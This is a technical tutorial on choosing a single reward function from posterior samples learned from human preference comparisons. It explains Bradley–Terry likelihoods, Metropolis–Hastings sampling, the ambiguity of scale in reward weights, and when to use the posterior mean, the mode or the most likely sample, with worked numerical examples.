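# Choosing one reward function from posterior samples: the most likely sample or the posterior mean

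## From preferences to samples of reward weights

A reward function scores the behaviour of a robot or computer program, with higher numbers for better behaviour. A planner or reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the behaviour with the highest total reward. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so researchers often infer them from people's choices. A person watches two short stretches of behaviour, picks the better one, and repeats this for dozens of pairs. Statistical inference turns these choices into a probability distribution over possible reward functions. That distribution is usually a list of candidates, often thousands, but the planner needs one. Most researchers give it either the most likely candidate or the average of the whole list, and the two can differ enough to change what the robot does.

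### Trajectories, features and linear rewards

A trajectory is a record of states and actions over some stretch of time, such as ten seconds of driving or one game of Breakout. A feature is a number computed from the trajectory. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, start with four features for a simulated car: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road, and avoiding a collision with another car. They evaluate each feature at every time step and add up the values, which gives one total per feature. Write Φ for that list of totals. The reward of the trajectory is a weighted sum,

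R = w·Φ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + …,

and the reward weights w are what the learner has to find out.

Two of those features are keeping speed and avoiding collisions, both scored so that zero is perfect and negative values are worse. Suppose that in trajectory A the car holds its speed but passes close to the other car, with Φ(A) = (−1, −3), while in trajectory B it brakes and keeps its distance, with Φ(B) = (−3, −1). Under the weights w = (0.6, 0.8), which favor safety over speed, the reward is −3.0 for A and −2.6 for B.

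A neural network can supply the features instead of a human designer. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) train a network on recordings of Atari games, freeze it, and use the 64 numbers in its last hidden layer as features. The reward is still linear in those 64 numbers. A linear reward can need more features than a nonlinear one, though. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) describe a robot that plays mini-golf with eight targets worth different amounts. A linear reward would need several features, such as the distance to each target, while a nonlinear one could use just the speed and angle of the shot.

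A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a set of probabilities over actions. One policy can produce many trajectories because chance is involved. The average of their feature totals is the policy's expected feature counts, Φ(π), and the policy's expected reward is w·Φ(π). For example, a policy that produces A half the time and B half the time has expected feature counts (−2, −2), so it earns −2.8 on average under the weights above. Brown and colleagues point out that one has to compute Φ(π) only once, and scoring the policy under another 100,000 weight vectors then takes one matrix multiplication.

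### The likelihood of an answer

People are not perfectly consistent, so the learner needs a model of how often a person picks the trajectory with the higher reward. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(B preferred to A | w) = exp(β w·Φ(B)) / [exp(β w·Φ(A)) + exp(β w·Φ(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·(Φ(B) − Φ(A)))).

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. The parameter β expresses confidence in the answers: at β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and as β grows the person picks the better trajectory almost without fail. In the driving example B leads by 0.4. With β = 1 the model gives a probability of 0.60 that the person picks B, and with β = 5 it gives 0.88. Brown and colleagues set β to 1 for Atari and to 50 for some small grid worlds. (Doubling w has the same effect as doubling β, a freedom of scale that the learner has to remove before comparing any estimates.)

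The model treats the answers as independent given w, so the probability of a set of comparisons D is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. This product, as a function of w with the answers fixed, is the preference likelihood. The logistic form above is the common noise model, though Bıyık and colleagues use one based on the normal distribution.

### From likelihood to posterior

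Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with a prior p(w), which expresses what the learner assumes about the weights before any answers come in:

p(w | D) = P(D | w) p(w) / Z, where Z = ∫ P(D | w) p(w) dw.

The result is the posterior. Suppose the only two candidates are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the second of which favours speed, and each has a prior probability of one half. If the person picks B, the likelihoods are 0.60 and 0.40, and so are the posterior probabilities. After two more answers of the same kind, on pairs with the same feature differences, the posterior probabilities are 0.77 and 0.23. Three answers that all favour the same candidate still don't rule out the other, which is typical of preference data because each comparison carries at most one bit of information.

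The constant Z is hard to compute. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) lists a finite set of weight vectors, scores each and divides by the total. This works when there are only a few weights. With ten possible values per weight, four features need 10,000 evaluations and the 64 features of the Atari work need 10⁶⁴. The product of many logistic terms and a prior also generally has no closed-form integral. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) say in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that they sample because they do not know the shape of the distribution.

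There is a one-weight case simple enough to solve exactly, and it is useful as a check on everything that follows. Suppose all pairs differ by one unit of a single feature, β = 1, and in five comparisons the person picks the trajectory with more of the feature four times. Write σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) for the probability of that choice. The likelihood is σ(w)⁴(1 − σ(w)). For the prior take the standard logistic curve, σ(w)(1 − σ(w)). This is a fairly neutral assumption, since, as *Logistic regression models* (2025) shows, it amounts to treating every choice probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible beforehand. Multiplying the two gives

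p(w | D) ∝ σ(w)⁵ (1 − σ(w))².

*Logistic-Beta Processes for Dependent Random Probabilities with Beta Marginals* (Lee, Zito and colleagues, 2024) sets out the properties of this family of curves, including the constant, which here makes the density exactly 30 times the product. The curve is lopsided: it drops steeply on the left, because four answers count against a negative w, and has a long tail on the right, where only one contrary answer and the prior count against a large positive w.

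### Metropolis–Hastings, step by step

The standard tool for real problems is a Markov chain, a sequence of weight vectors in which each depends only on the one before. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm builds a chain in which, as the chain grows, the fraction of vectors in each region approaches that region's posterior probability. Let s(w) = P(D | w) p(w), the posterior density without its normalizing constant.

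1. Start from some w and compute s(w).
2. Propose a new vector w′ by adding a little random noise to w.
3. Compute s(w′) and the ratio r = s(w′)/s(w).
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below r, move to w′. Otherwise stay, and enter the old w in the list a second time.
5. Return to step 2.

On the one-weight curve, a proposal from 0.6 to 1.2 raises s from 0.0141 to 0.0144, so the chain always moves. A proposal from 1.2 to 2.4 lowers s to 0.0045, a ratio of 0.31, so the chain moves about three times in ten. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) explains that these downhill moves keep the chain exploring; without them it would climb to the nearest peak and stop. The repeated entries give the high parts of the curve their proper weight in any average, so deleting them as duplicates gives the wrong mean.

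Z would appear in both s(w′) and s(w), so it cancels in the ratio, as *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) notes. The proposals must still be able to eventually reach every region with positive posterior probability. *The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2015) warns that a poor choice of proposal can keep the chain from converging in any reasonable time.

Brown and colleagues use almost exactly this scheme. They start from a random vector of length one, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 in most games, and rescale each proposal to length one. They run 200,000 steps, discard the first 5,000, and thin the rest because neighbouring samples are strongly correlated. The accuracy of an average from such a chain depends on that correlation as well as on the number of samples.

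The ratio in step 3 assumes that proposing w′ from w is as probable as proposing w from w′. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, give the general rule, which divides each density by the probability of proposing that point. They draw each proposal independently from the prior, so the prior also cancels, leaving a ratio of likelihoods.

The program has already computed s(w) for every sample in the list. If it stores these values, one per sample, it can sort them to find the sample with the highest density. Katz and colleagues reuse these unnormalised values to choose the next question for the user, looking for two weight vectors that are both probable and far apart. However, the ranking depends on which likelihood the program used to compute the stored values. Bıyık and Sadigh replace the logistic likelihood with a simpler approximation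 to speed up sampling, so sorting by their stored values ranks the samples under the approximation.

### Four estimates from one curve

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the w that makes the observed answers most probable, regardless of the prior. The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate, also called the posterior mode, is the w with the highest posterior density. The posterior mean is the average of w under the posterior, and the sample mean, which is the average of a list of samples, estimates it. The most likely sample is the one in the list with the highest likelihood or posterior density. Unlike the maximum-likelihood estimate, the MAP estimate and the posterior mean, it depends on which points the chain reached.

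Suppose a very short run on the one-weight curve leaves these five draws:

| Draw w | Likelihood | Likelihood × prior |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.023 | 0.0056 |
| 0.6 | 0.062 | 0.0141 |
| 1.2 | 0.081 | 0.0144 |
| 1.7 | 0.079 | 0.0103 |
| 2.4 | 0.059 | 0.0045 |

The likelihood peaks where σ(w) equals the observed share of four in five, at w = ln 4 = 1.386. Setting the slope of the log posterior density to zero, as in *Laplace Matching for fast Approximate Inference in Latent Gaussian Models* (2021), gives a posterior mode of ln(5/2) = 0.916. The formula in Lee and colleagues gives a posterior mean of 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 1.083. The most likely of the five draws is 1.2, whether they are scored by likelihood or by posterior density. The average of the draws is 1.14, which differs from the posterior mean because it only approximates it.

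The long right tail pulls the mean above the mode. The median, about 1.02, falls between them, and *On the median of the beta distribution* (2026) proves that it does so on every lopsided curve of this family. The gaps are modest compared with the posterior's standard deviation of 0.93. The maximum likelihood estimate predicts that the person will pick the trajectory with more of the feature 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the MAP estimate, 75% for the mean and 77% for the most likely sample.

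If all five answers in this example had agreed, the maximum-likelihood estimate would not exist, because the likelihood σ(w)⁵ keeps rising as w grows. The MAP estimate also depends on the coordinates, since the prior is flat over choice probabilities but not over w. The posterior density peaks at 0.80, the maximum-likelihood estimate, when plotted against the choice probability, but at the point corresponding to 0.71 when plotted against w.

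### Where the choice arises

In robotics, people find it hard to steer an arm with many joints well enough to demonstrate a task. They also tend to want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do, according to research that Bıyık and colleagues cite. Asking people to compare two trajectories avoids both problems. Some methods in this field don't use posterior samples. For example, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) derives its approach from MAP estimation, with a Gaussian prior centred on a reward function that the designer supplies.

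Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, assuming the demonstrator acts almost optimally for it. The Bayesian version yields a posterior over reward functions, usually as samples. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) reports that Ramachandran and Amir used the sample mean in 2007 and that Choi and Kim later proposed the MAP reward instead. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) allows either and describes extracting an estimate of the MAP reward from the chain of samples. If that estimate is picked from the samples, it is the most likely sample and may miss the posterior's true peak. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) infers preferences from the state in which a robot finds its surroundings. The researchers tried averaging a chain of samples, found it slower and noisier than a gradient search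 for the maximum, and dropped it.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning was once too slow for large problems because it had to solve a planning problem for every proposed reward function. Brown and colleagues estimated that a single sample would take more than ten hours on Atari. Using 66 preference labels and precomputed features, they drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

The reward model for a language model is usually a large neural network. The standard method, which *UBP2* (2026) also uses for control tasks, fits one network by maximum likelihood, so it produces no list of samples. Developers do use weight vectors when they combine several existing reward scores and want to know how much each matters to a given user. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) models this with non-negative weights that sum to one, a prior that treats all the scores alike, and a Bradley–Terry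 likelihood whose temperature (the inverse of β) is also unknown. Its sampler draws the weights and the temperature together and then averages over the temperature, giving a separate posterior over weights for each user profile.

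## Fix the scale before comparing or averaging

The weights in *The Missing Coefficients* are defined to add up to one. Learners need some rule of this kind because answers to preference questions don't determine the length of the weight vector w (its L2 norm, √(w₁² + w₂² + …)). Two samples can point in the same direction, and so lead to the same behaviour, even if one is ten times as long. The average and the most likely sample both depend on these lengths, so comparing the two estimates means little until the samples share a scale.

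### Same policy, different length

Multiplying w by a positive number c multiplies the reward of every policy by c, since (cw)·Φ(π) = c(w·Φ(π)). The order of the policies doesn't change, so the best one is still the best. In the driving example, replacing the weights (0.6, 0.8) with (6, 8) multiplies both rewards by ten, and B still has the higher reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no number of comparisons made by a person who never errs can reveal c.

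Planners that add a bonus for randomness, called an entropy bonus, are an exception. Many reinforcement learning algorithms do this, and Skalse and colleagues show that the resulting policies depend on the scale of the reward. In a single decision between two actions, if one earns 1 more than the other and the bonus has a weight of 1, the policy picks the better action 73% of the time. Multiplying the reward by ten raises that to 99.995%. Anyone using such an algorithm has to set the length of w and the weight of the bonus together.

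The Bradley–Terry likelihood depends on w and β only through their product βw, so no amount of data can separate the two. The weights (3, 4) with β = 1 give every answer the same probability as (0.6, 0.8) with β = 5. *The Missing Coefficients* adds that the answers determine βw only if the feature differences between the compared trajectories span the feature space. For example, if no pair differs in lane keeping, the likelihood does not depend on the lane-keeping weight, and anything the posterior shows about that weight comes from the prior.

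### When the length means something

Noisy answers can contain more information about rewards than perfect ones. A person who never errs picks B whether its reward is higher by 0.4 or by 40. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a person picks B 60% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so the frequency reveals the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues prove that with β known and unlimited data, such comparisons recover the size of the rewards as well as their order. They also warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

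Under those conditions, length measures strength of preference. Suppose two users answer with equal care, and the learner infers (1, 0) for one and (0, 10) for the other. On pairs that differ by one unit of the feature they care about, the first user picks the trajectory with more of it 73% of the time, and the second does so almost always. A designer who wants one robot to serve both might reasonably keep the lengths as they are so that the second user's stronger preference counts for more.

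But the same difference in length can come from one user on two days. Say the true direction is (0.6, 0.8), and under it B's reward is 0.4 higher than A's. On a good day the user picks B 88% of the time, but on another day, after an hour of questions, only 60%. A learner that fixes β at 1 infers a vector of length 5 from the first day and length 1 from the second, although the user wants the same thing on both. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with preferences between language model outputs, notes that standard methods use one fixed β for the overall noisiness of the feedback. It proposes lowering β for feedback that cognitive biases probably distort and raising it for more reliable feedback.

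Rescaling w cannot fix every error in β. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature its own β in each question, since people may attend to one feature and overlook another. Suppose a driver's true weights are (0.6, 0.8), but the driver pays only half as much attention to the second feature, safety, as to speed. The answers then follow the weights (0.6, 0.4). Under these weights, A earns −1.8 and B earns −2.2, which reverses the driver's true preference. A learner with a single β therefore gets the direction of w wrong, and rescaling changes only its length.

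For a single user with a guessed β, the length of the reward vector reflects both how strongly the user prefers more safety and how carefully they answer. Unless β has been measured separately, it is safer to treat the length as an artefact.

### What length does to the average

Take two equally probable samples, (1, 0) and (0, 10). Their average is (0.5, 5), which points about 6 degrees away from the second axis. Scaled to length one, the samples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average (0.5, 0.5) lies on the diagonal. This scaling can change which policy the robot chooses. Suppose policy P has expected feature counts (4, 1) and policy Q has (1, 2). Under (0.5, 5), P has an expected reward of 7 and Q has 10.5, so the robot chooses Q. Under (0.5, 0.5), P has 2.5 and Q has 1.5, so it chooses P.

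Each sample is a length ℓ times a unit vector u, so the average of the raw samples, E[w] = E[ℓu], weights each direction by its sample's length. In the example, the second direction counts ten times as much as the first, even though the posterior gives them equal probability. This weighting is right if ℓ is strength of preference, but wrong if ℓ comes from a guess about β.

Normalising has its own problem, because the length of w depends on the units of the features. Suppose the second feature is a distance in metres, and the samples are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average gives the two features equal weight. If the distance is in centimetres instead, the second sample becomes (0, 0.01), and normalising stretches it back to (0, 1). The average is again (0.5, 0.5), but the second weight is now per centimetre, so the average in the old units is (0.5, 50). The features therefore need a common scale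 before the weights are normalised. *The Missing Coefficients* standardises each reward score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both estimated on separate data. It then divides each difference between two outputs by its largest component. This keeps the differences within fixed bounds, but a pair with a slight difference then counts like a pair with a large one.

The average of unit vectors usually has length less than 1. Here (0.5, 0.5) has length 0.71, and the more the samples' directions are spread out, the shorter the average gets. This length is worth recording before rescaling because it is an easy-to-compute measure of that spread.

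### What length does to the maximum

Suppose some w puts the preferred trajectory ahead in every comparison, by margins m₁, m₂, … that are all positive. The likelihood of cw is

σ(βcm₁) × σ(βcm₂) × …,

and every factor rises towards 1 as c grows. As with five unanimous answers in the one-weight example, no finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists. Statisticians call such data separable. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) states the exact condition for logistic models: the estimate exists if and only if the data overlap, meaning that every nonzero w gets at least one answer right and at least one wrong.

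Quasi-complete separation is a borderline case in which some w gets no pair wrong but predicts a tie for some pairs. The likelihood still rises without reaching a peak, but towards a limit below 1. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, this case appears as fitted probabilities of exactly 1 for some comparisons while others stay uncertain.

The original Bradley–Terry model gives each item its own strength instead of computing it from features. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) uses a condition that Ford published in 1957 for the existence of this model's maximum likelihood estimate. In a graph with an arrow from each item to every item it has beaten, the estimate exists only if every item can be reached from every other by following arrows, so a single unbeaten item rules it out. Forcing the strengths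 to sum to one does not relax the condition, because this only removes a common factor from the strengths, and the unbeaten item's odds against the rest still grow without limit.

Separable data are normal when there are many features and few trajectories. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, compare every pair among 12 recorded Atari games, which makes 66 comparisons, and describe each game by 65 features. Unless the 12 feature vectors happen to be linearly dependent, one can find weights that give the 12 games any rewards whatsoever, so some w fits every possible ranking perfectly. With a flat prior over weights of any length the posterior would then have infinite total mass, and the mean would not exist either. (They avoid this by holding the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, at one.)

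A prior that falls off with distance also solves the problem. For the five unanimous answers of the one-weight example, still with β = 1 but now with a standard normal prior, the log posterior is

g(w) = 5 ln σ(w) − w²/2 + constant.

Setting its slope to zero gives 5(1 − σ(w)) = w, which holds at w = 1.178, the posterior mode. The mean needs an integral, but a second-order correction gets close to it:

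mean ≈ mode + g‴ / (2(g″)²).

At the mode, g″ = −1.90 and g‴ = 0.476, so the correction is 0.066 and the approximate mean is 1.243. Numerical integration gives a mean of 1.238. The mode and the mean hardly differ in practice. The predicted probability that the person picks the trajectory with more of the feature is 76% using the mode and 78% using the mean.

These values depend heavily on the prior, though. With a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the same five answers give a mode of 2.74 and a mean of 3.43, and the gap between them grows from 0.06 to 0.69. When the answers are all consistent, the data always favor a w further from zero, and only the prior limits how far it goes.

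Fixing w at length one does not solve the problem if the learner also fits β. When the answers are consistent, the likelihood rises as β grows, so β needs its own prior or bound.

Length can also decide which sample counts as the most likely. Suppose a person twice picks the better trajectory, on pairs with feature differences (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), and β = 1. The sample (0.71, 0.71) has a likelihood of 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, and the sample (0, 10) has a likelihood of 0.88. If we shorten the second sample to (0, 1), so that both have length 1, the second sample's likelihood drops to 0.40. The first sample's direction therefore explains the answers better at equal length, but a program that sorts the samples by likelihood without rescaling them will rank the second one first.

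The approximation that Bıyık and Sadigh use to speed up sampling creates ties between samples. For each answer, it multiplies the likelihood by min(1, exp(m)), where m is the margin in favour of the trajectory the person picked. This factor is 1 whenever m is positive. If the answers are consistent, every sample that agrees with all of them has a likelihood of exactly 1, and the "most likely" sample is whichever of these the program lists first.

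### The mode depends on the coordinates

Even with the length of w fixed, there are several ways to write its direction. With two positive weights, one way is to use the angle θ between w and the first axis, where tan θ = w₂/w₁. If the posterior is uniform over angles from 0 to 90 degrees, every angle has the same density, so there is no mode.

Now describe the same posterior by the ratio t = w₂/w₁. Equal steps in the angle correspond to ever larger steps in t, which thins out the density at large t. The rule for changing variables multiplies the old density by |dθ/dt|:

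p(t) = (2/π) × 1/(1 + t²).

This density is highest at t = 0, so the MAP estimate gives the second feature no weight. The inverse ratio w₁/w₂ has the same density, so the MAP estimate in that coordinate gives the first feature no weight. When the weights sum to one, the natural coordinate is the share s = w₂/(w₁ + w₂). Its density is (2/π)/(s² + (1 − s)²), which peaks at s = ½, where the weights are equal. The same distribution can therefore have no mode, a mode at either extreme or a mode in the middle, depending on the coordinate.

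The likelihood of a reward function is the same in any coordinates, so picking the sample with the highest likelihood gives the same result in all of them. Posterior density depends on the coordinates, so the sample with the highest density can change with them. *The Missing Coefficients* computes its MAP estimate in transformed coordinates and includes the Jacobian, the factor for the change of variables. Its MAP weights are therefore the mode in those coordinates and may not be the mode in the original weights.

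The mean represents the same reward function after a linear change of coordinates, such as new units for a feature, provided that one averages before normalising. Nonlinear changes alter it. For two samples at 0 and 80 degrees, averaging the angles gives 40 degrees. Averaging the ratios, 0 and 5.67, gives 2.84, which corresponds to 71 degrees, and averaging the shares gives a result equivalent to 36 degrees. For the uniform posterior above, the mean of the ratio is infinite. This dependence on coordinates is milder than the mode's in one respect, because the mean has a natural choice of coordinates. Rewards are linear in w, so averaging weight vectors averages the rewards they assign, while averaging angles or ratios does not.

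### The conventions in use

Researchers remove the freedom of scale in different ways, and the average of the same samples depends on which one they use. Take the samples (1, 0) and (3, 3):

| Rule | Samples after rescaling | Angle of the average from the first axis |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) and (3, 3) | 36.9° |
| L2 norm of one | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 22.5° |
| L1 norm of one | (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) | 18.4° |

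Scaling weight vectors to an L1 norm of one shortens diagonal vectors more than vectors along an axis, so diagonal vectors count for less in the average. It affects the maximum even more. Suppose the only comparison favours a trajectory that leads by 1 in the first feature and 0.8 in the second. Among vectors with an L2 norm of one, (0.78, 0.62) has the highest likelihood. Among those with an L1 norm of one, (1, 0) does, which ignores the second feature even though the trajectory's lead there was almost as large. An L1 constraint suits weights that someone will read as percentages, but the maximum under it often has zero weights only because of the constraint's shape.

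Robotics papers often use a uniform prior over the whole unit ball (all vectors of length at most one), not just its surface. Bıyık and Sadigh justify this by saying that changing the length of w does not change the preferences. That is true for error-free answers, but their logistic model has no separate β, so a longer w means more consistent answers. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) still uses the ball for linear rewards. Its neural network rewards have no single w to bound, so it penalises large predicted rewards instead. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) average the samples in the ball and score the result by its angle to the true weights, which ignores length.

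Restricting the weights to the unit ball limits the distortion from unequal lengths but does not eliminate it. Under the uniform prior, the average length for d features is d/(d + 1), which is 0.8 for the four features of the driving task and 0.98 for 64 features, because almost all the volume of a 64-dimensional ball is near its surface. The restriction also limits the probabilities the model can assign. If the feature difference has length one and β = 1, no answer can have a probability above 0.73, however decisive the person is.

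When comparisons contain no noise, only a bound sets the scale of w. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, use a language model to label pairs and assume that its labels are error-free. They look for any w that puts each preferred trajectory ahead by a margin ε while keeping the L1 norm below a bound B. Multiplying w, ε and B by the same positive number leaves both conditions unchanged, so only the ratio ε/B matters. All vectors that meet the conditions fit the labels equally well, so there is no likelihood to rank them by.

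A Gaussian prior allows weight vectors of any length but makes long ones improbable. If it has the same variance in every direction, it is equivalent to a uniform prior over directions and a separate prior over lengths. Drawing samples with β = 1 and normalising them afterwards is then the same as treating β as unknown and averaging over it. This is attractive, but the implied prior on β changes with the number of features. Standard normal weights have a typical length of about 2 for four features and about 8 for 64, which corresponds to unit vectors with β near 2 and 8.

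Another option is to fix the vector's length and estimate β explicitly. If a unit vector puts B ahead by 0.4 and the person picks B 88% of the time when asked repeatedly, then β = ln(0.88/0.12)/0.4, or about 5. More realistically, one chooses the β that best predicts held-out answers. *The Missing Coefficients* uses a prior with a median of 2 for the temperature τ = 1/β. With τ fixed at 1, its normalised differences would limit all choice probabilities to between 0.27 and 0.73. Estimating β takes more work, but this is the only convention here that separates what the user wants from how consistently they answer.

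### An order of operations

For one user and a linear reward, the following order avoids the problems above:

1. Put the features on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation over a fixed set of trajectories.
2. Fix the L2 norm of w at one, unless the weights have to be non-negative shares that sum to one.
3. Estimate β from repeated or held-out answers, or give it a prior and sample it together with w. Check whether the comparisons are separable. If they are, expect the prior on β to matter.
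4. Draw the samples under these constraints. If an existing list contains vectors of mixed length, normalise each vector and compute its likelihood again with the chosen β, because the stored values belong to the old lengths.
5. Pick the most likely sample from these new values. If the prior is to count as well, state the coordinates in which the density is measured.
6. Average the normalised vectors, record the length of the average, and only then rescale it to one.
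7. Give both estimates to the planner at the same length, with the same entropy bonus.

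## Decide which error counts

With all samples on one scale, the choice between the mean and the mode depends on how bad different errors are. A loss function L(w, a) measures how bad it is to report a when the true weights are w. Since w is unknown, the learner averages the loss over the posterior and reports the a with the lowest average. Statisticians call this value the Bayes estimate for that loss. The mean and the mode are Bayes estimates for different losses.

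Suppose the posterior contains three weight vectors, each of length one, and the robot has three options: x with features (1, 0), y with (0, 1) and z with (0.7, 0.7).

| Weights | Probability | Reward of x | Reward of y | Reward of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| (0, 1) | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The most likely sample is (1, 0). The mean is 0.40 × (1, 0) + 0.35 × (0, 1) + 0.25 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.55, 0.55), which is not one of the three candidates.

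### Distance from the true weights

Take squared error first, L(w, a) = ‖w − a‖², and write m for the posterior mean. Splitting w − a into (w − m) + (m − a) and averaging gives

E‖w − a‖² = E‖w − m‖² + ‖m − a‖².

The cross term disappears because w − m averages to zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on a, and the second is zero only at a = m, so the mean minimizes expected squared error. In the example, that error is 0.395 for the mean and 0.900 for the mode.

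*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) recommends the mean on these grounds when the goal is to learn the reward function itself. One of its examples is a poker program that models its opponents' preferences, such as a liking for certain hands.

*Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ₁ Loss* (2014) notes that the mean is the Bayes estimate for every Bregman divergence, not only squared error. A Bregman divergence takes a convex function F and measures how far F(w) lies above the tangent to F at a. The tangent is linear in w, so its average over the posterior is its height at the posterior mean m. That height is at most F(m) and equals F(m) when a = m, so the expected gap is smallest there. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is also a Bregman divergence, so the mean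 is a natural choice for weights that are shares summing to one.

Absolute error, the sum of |wᵢ − aᵢ|, gives the median of each weight instead. In the example this is (0.6, 0.8), which happens to be one of the candidates. Medians can break a constraint that the mean satisfies. If three shares must sum to one and are equally likely to be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), the median of each share is zero and the mean is one third.

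### All-or-nothing error

Now suppose every wrong estimate has a loss of 1, however close it is, and an exact match has a loss of 0. With finitely many candidates, the expected loss of an estimate *a* is 1 − P(*a*), so the best estimate is the most probable candidate, the mode. *A taxonomy of estimator consistency on discrete estimation problems* (2019) defines MAP estimation this way. In the example, the mode is wrong with probability 0.60, while the mean is always wrong because it isn't one of the candidates.

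The maximum-likelihood estimate also has its own loss. *Inferences from prior-based loss functions* (2011) divides the all-or-nothing loss by the prior probability of the true value, so that missing an improbable truth is penalized more. The best estimate is then the one with the highest ratio of posterior to prior probability, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the likelihood. If the prior probabilities in the example were 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the ratios would be 0.8, 1.4 and 1.0, and the best estimate would be (0, 1). A robot's designer has little apparent reason to want this loss, since it penalizes a mistake about an unusual user more than the same mistake about a typical one.

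If w is continuous, an exact match has probability zero, so the loss needs a tolerance ε. The loss is 0 if the estimate lies within ε of w and 1 otherwise. The best estimate is the centre of the interval (or ball) of radius ε that contains the most probability. On the one-weight curve from earlier, that interval has equal density at both ends. Solving for its centre gives 1.18 for ε = 2, 0.99 for ε = 1 and 0.917 for ε = 0.1. As ε shrinks, the centre approaches the mode at 0.916.

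This limit does not always hold, though textbooks often present it as a general fact. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (Bassett and Deride, 2016) gives a counterexample. Its density has a single highest point, a sharp spike of height 1 at zero, and infinitely many plateaus further out, each narrower than the last and closer to height 1. Because the spike's sides fall so steeply, for any small tolerance some plateau is just wide enough to hold more probability than the spike. As the tolerance shrinks, the best estimate moves to ever more distant plateaus and never approaches zero.

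Preference posteriors are rarely this strange. Bassett and Deride prove that the limit holds if the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is when the Bradley–Terry likelihood is combined with a Gaussian prior or a uniform prior over the unit ball. The limit also holds if there is some level that the density exceeds only on a bounded region with nonzero volume. Any continuous density over a bounded range of angles meets this condition.

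This loss penalizes a near miss as much as a complete reversal of the user's preferences. With ε = 0.1 on the one-weight curve, the mode falls within the tolerance about 9.1% of the time and the mean about 8.9%. A designer who picks the mode under this loss gains 0.2 percentage points and ignores how large the error is in the other 91% of cases.

Maximising the chance of taking the best option requires adding up the probability of all the weight vectors that favour each option, which neither the mode nor the mean does. In the example, the mode does lead to the option most likely to be best, since x is best with probability 0.40, y with 0.35 and z with 0.25. But this depends on which candidates favour the same option. If (0.6, 0.8) is replaced by (0.1, 0.995), under which y is best, then y is the best option with probability 0.60, yet the mode is still (1, 0) and a planner that uses it still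 takes x.

### Cosine similarity

Because the length of w is often arbitrary, researchers tend to score an estimate by its direction, usually with cosine similarity. This is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If w and the estimate a both have length one, the score is a·w, and its posterior average is a·m, where m is the posterior mean of w. This average is highest when a points in the same direction as m, so the best estimate is the normalised mean m/‖m‖, and its expected score is ‖m‖.

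In the example, the normalised mean is (0.71, 0.71) and has an expected score of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for the mode. An experiment that ranks estimates by cosine similarity therefore favours the normalised mean before it is run, at least when the posterior is accurate.

Scoring by the angle itself changes the best choice to (0.6, 0.8). Its average angle to the true weights is 34.2 degrees, compared with 35.8 degrees for the normalised mean and 44.8 degrees for the mode. The three candidates lie at 0, 53 and 90 degrees from the first axis, and the average angular error is lowest at their median, which is (0.6, 0.8) at 53 degrees, just as absolute error led to the median of each weight.

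### Policy loss

A robot's user feels none of these errors directly. What matters to the user is how much reward the robot gives up by following a policy chosen for the wrong weights. Let V(w) be the highest reward that any policy can earn under w. The policy loss of a policy π is

L(w, π) = V(w) − w·Φ(π).

Its average over the posterior is

E[L(w, π)] = E[V(w)] − m·Φ(π).

The term E[V(w)] is the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest expected loss is the one with the highest m·Φ(π), which is the optimal policy for the mean reward. This result is Theorem 3 of Ramachandran and Amir, in the notation of linear rewards.

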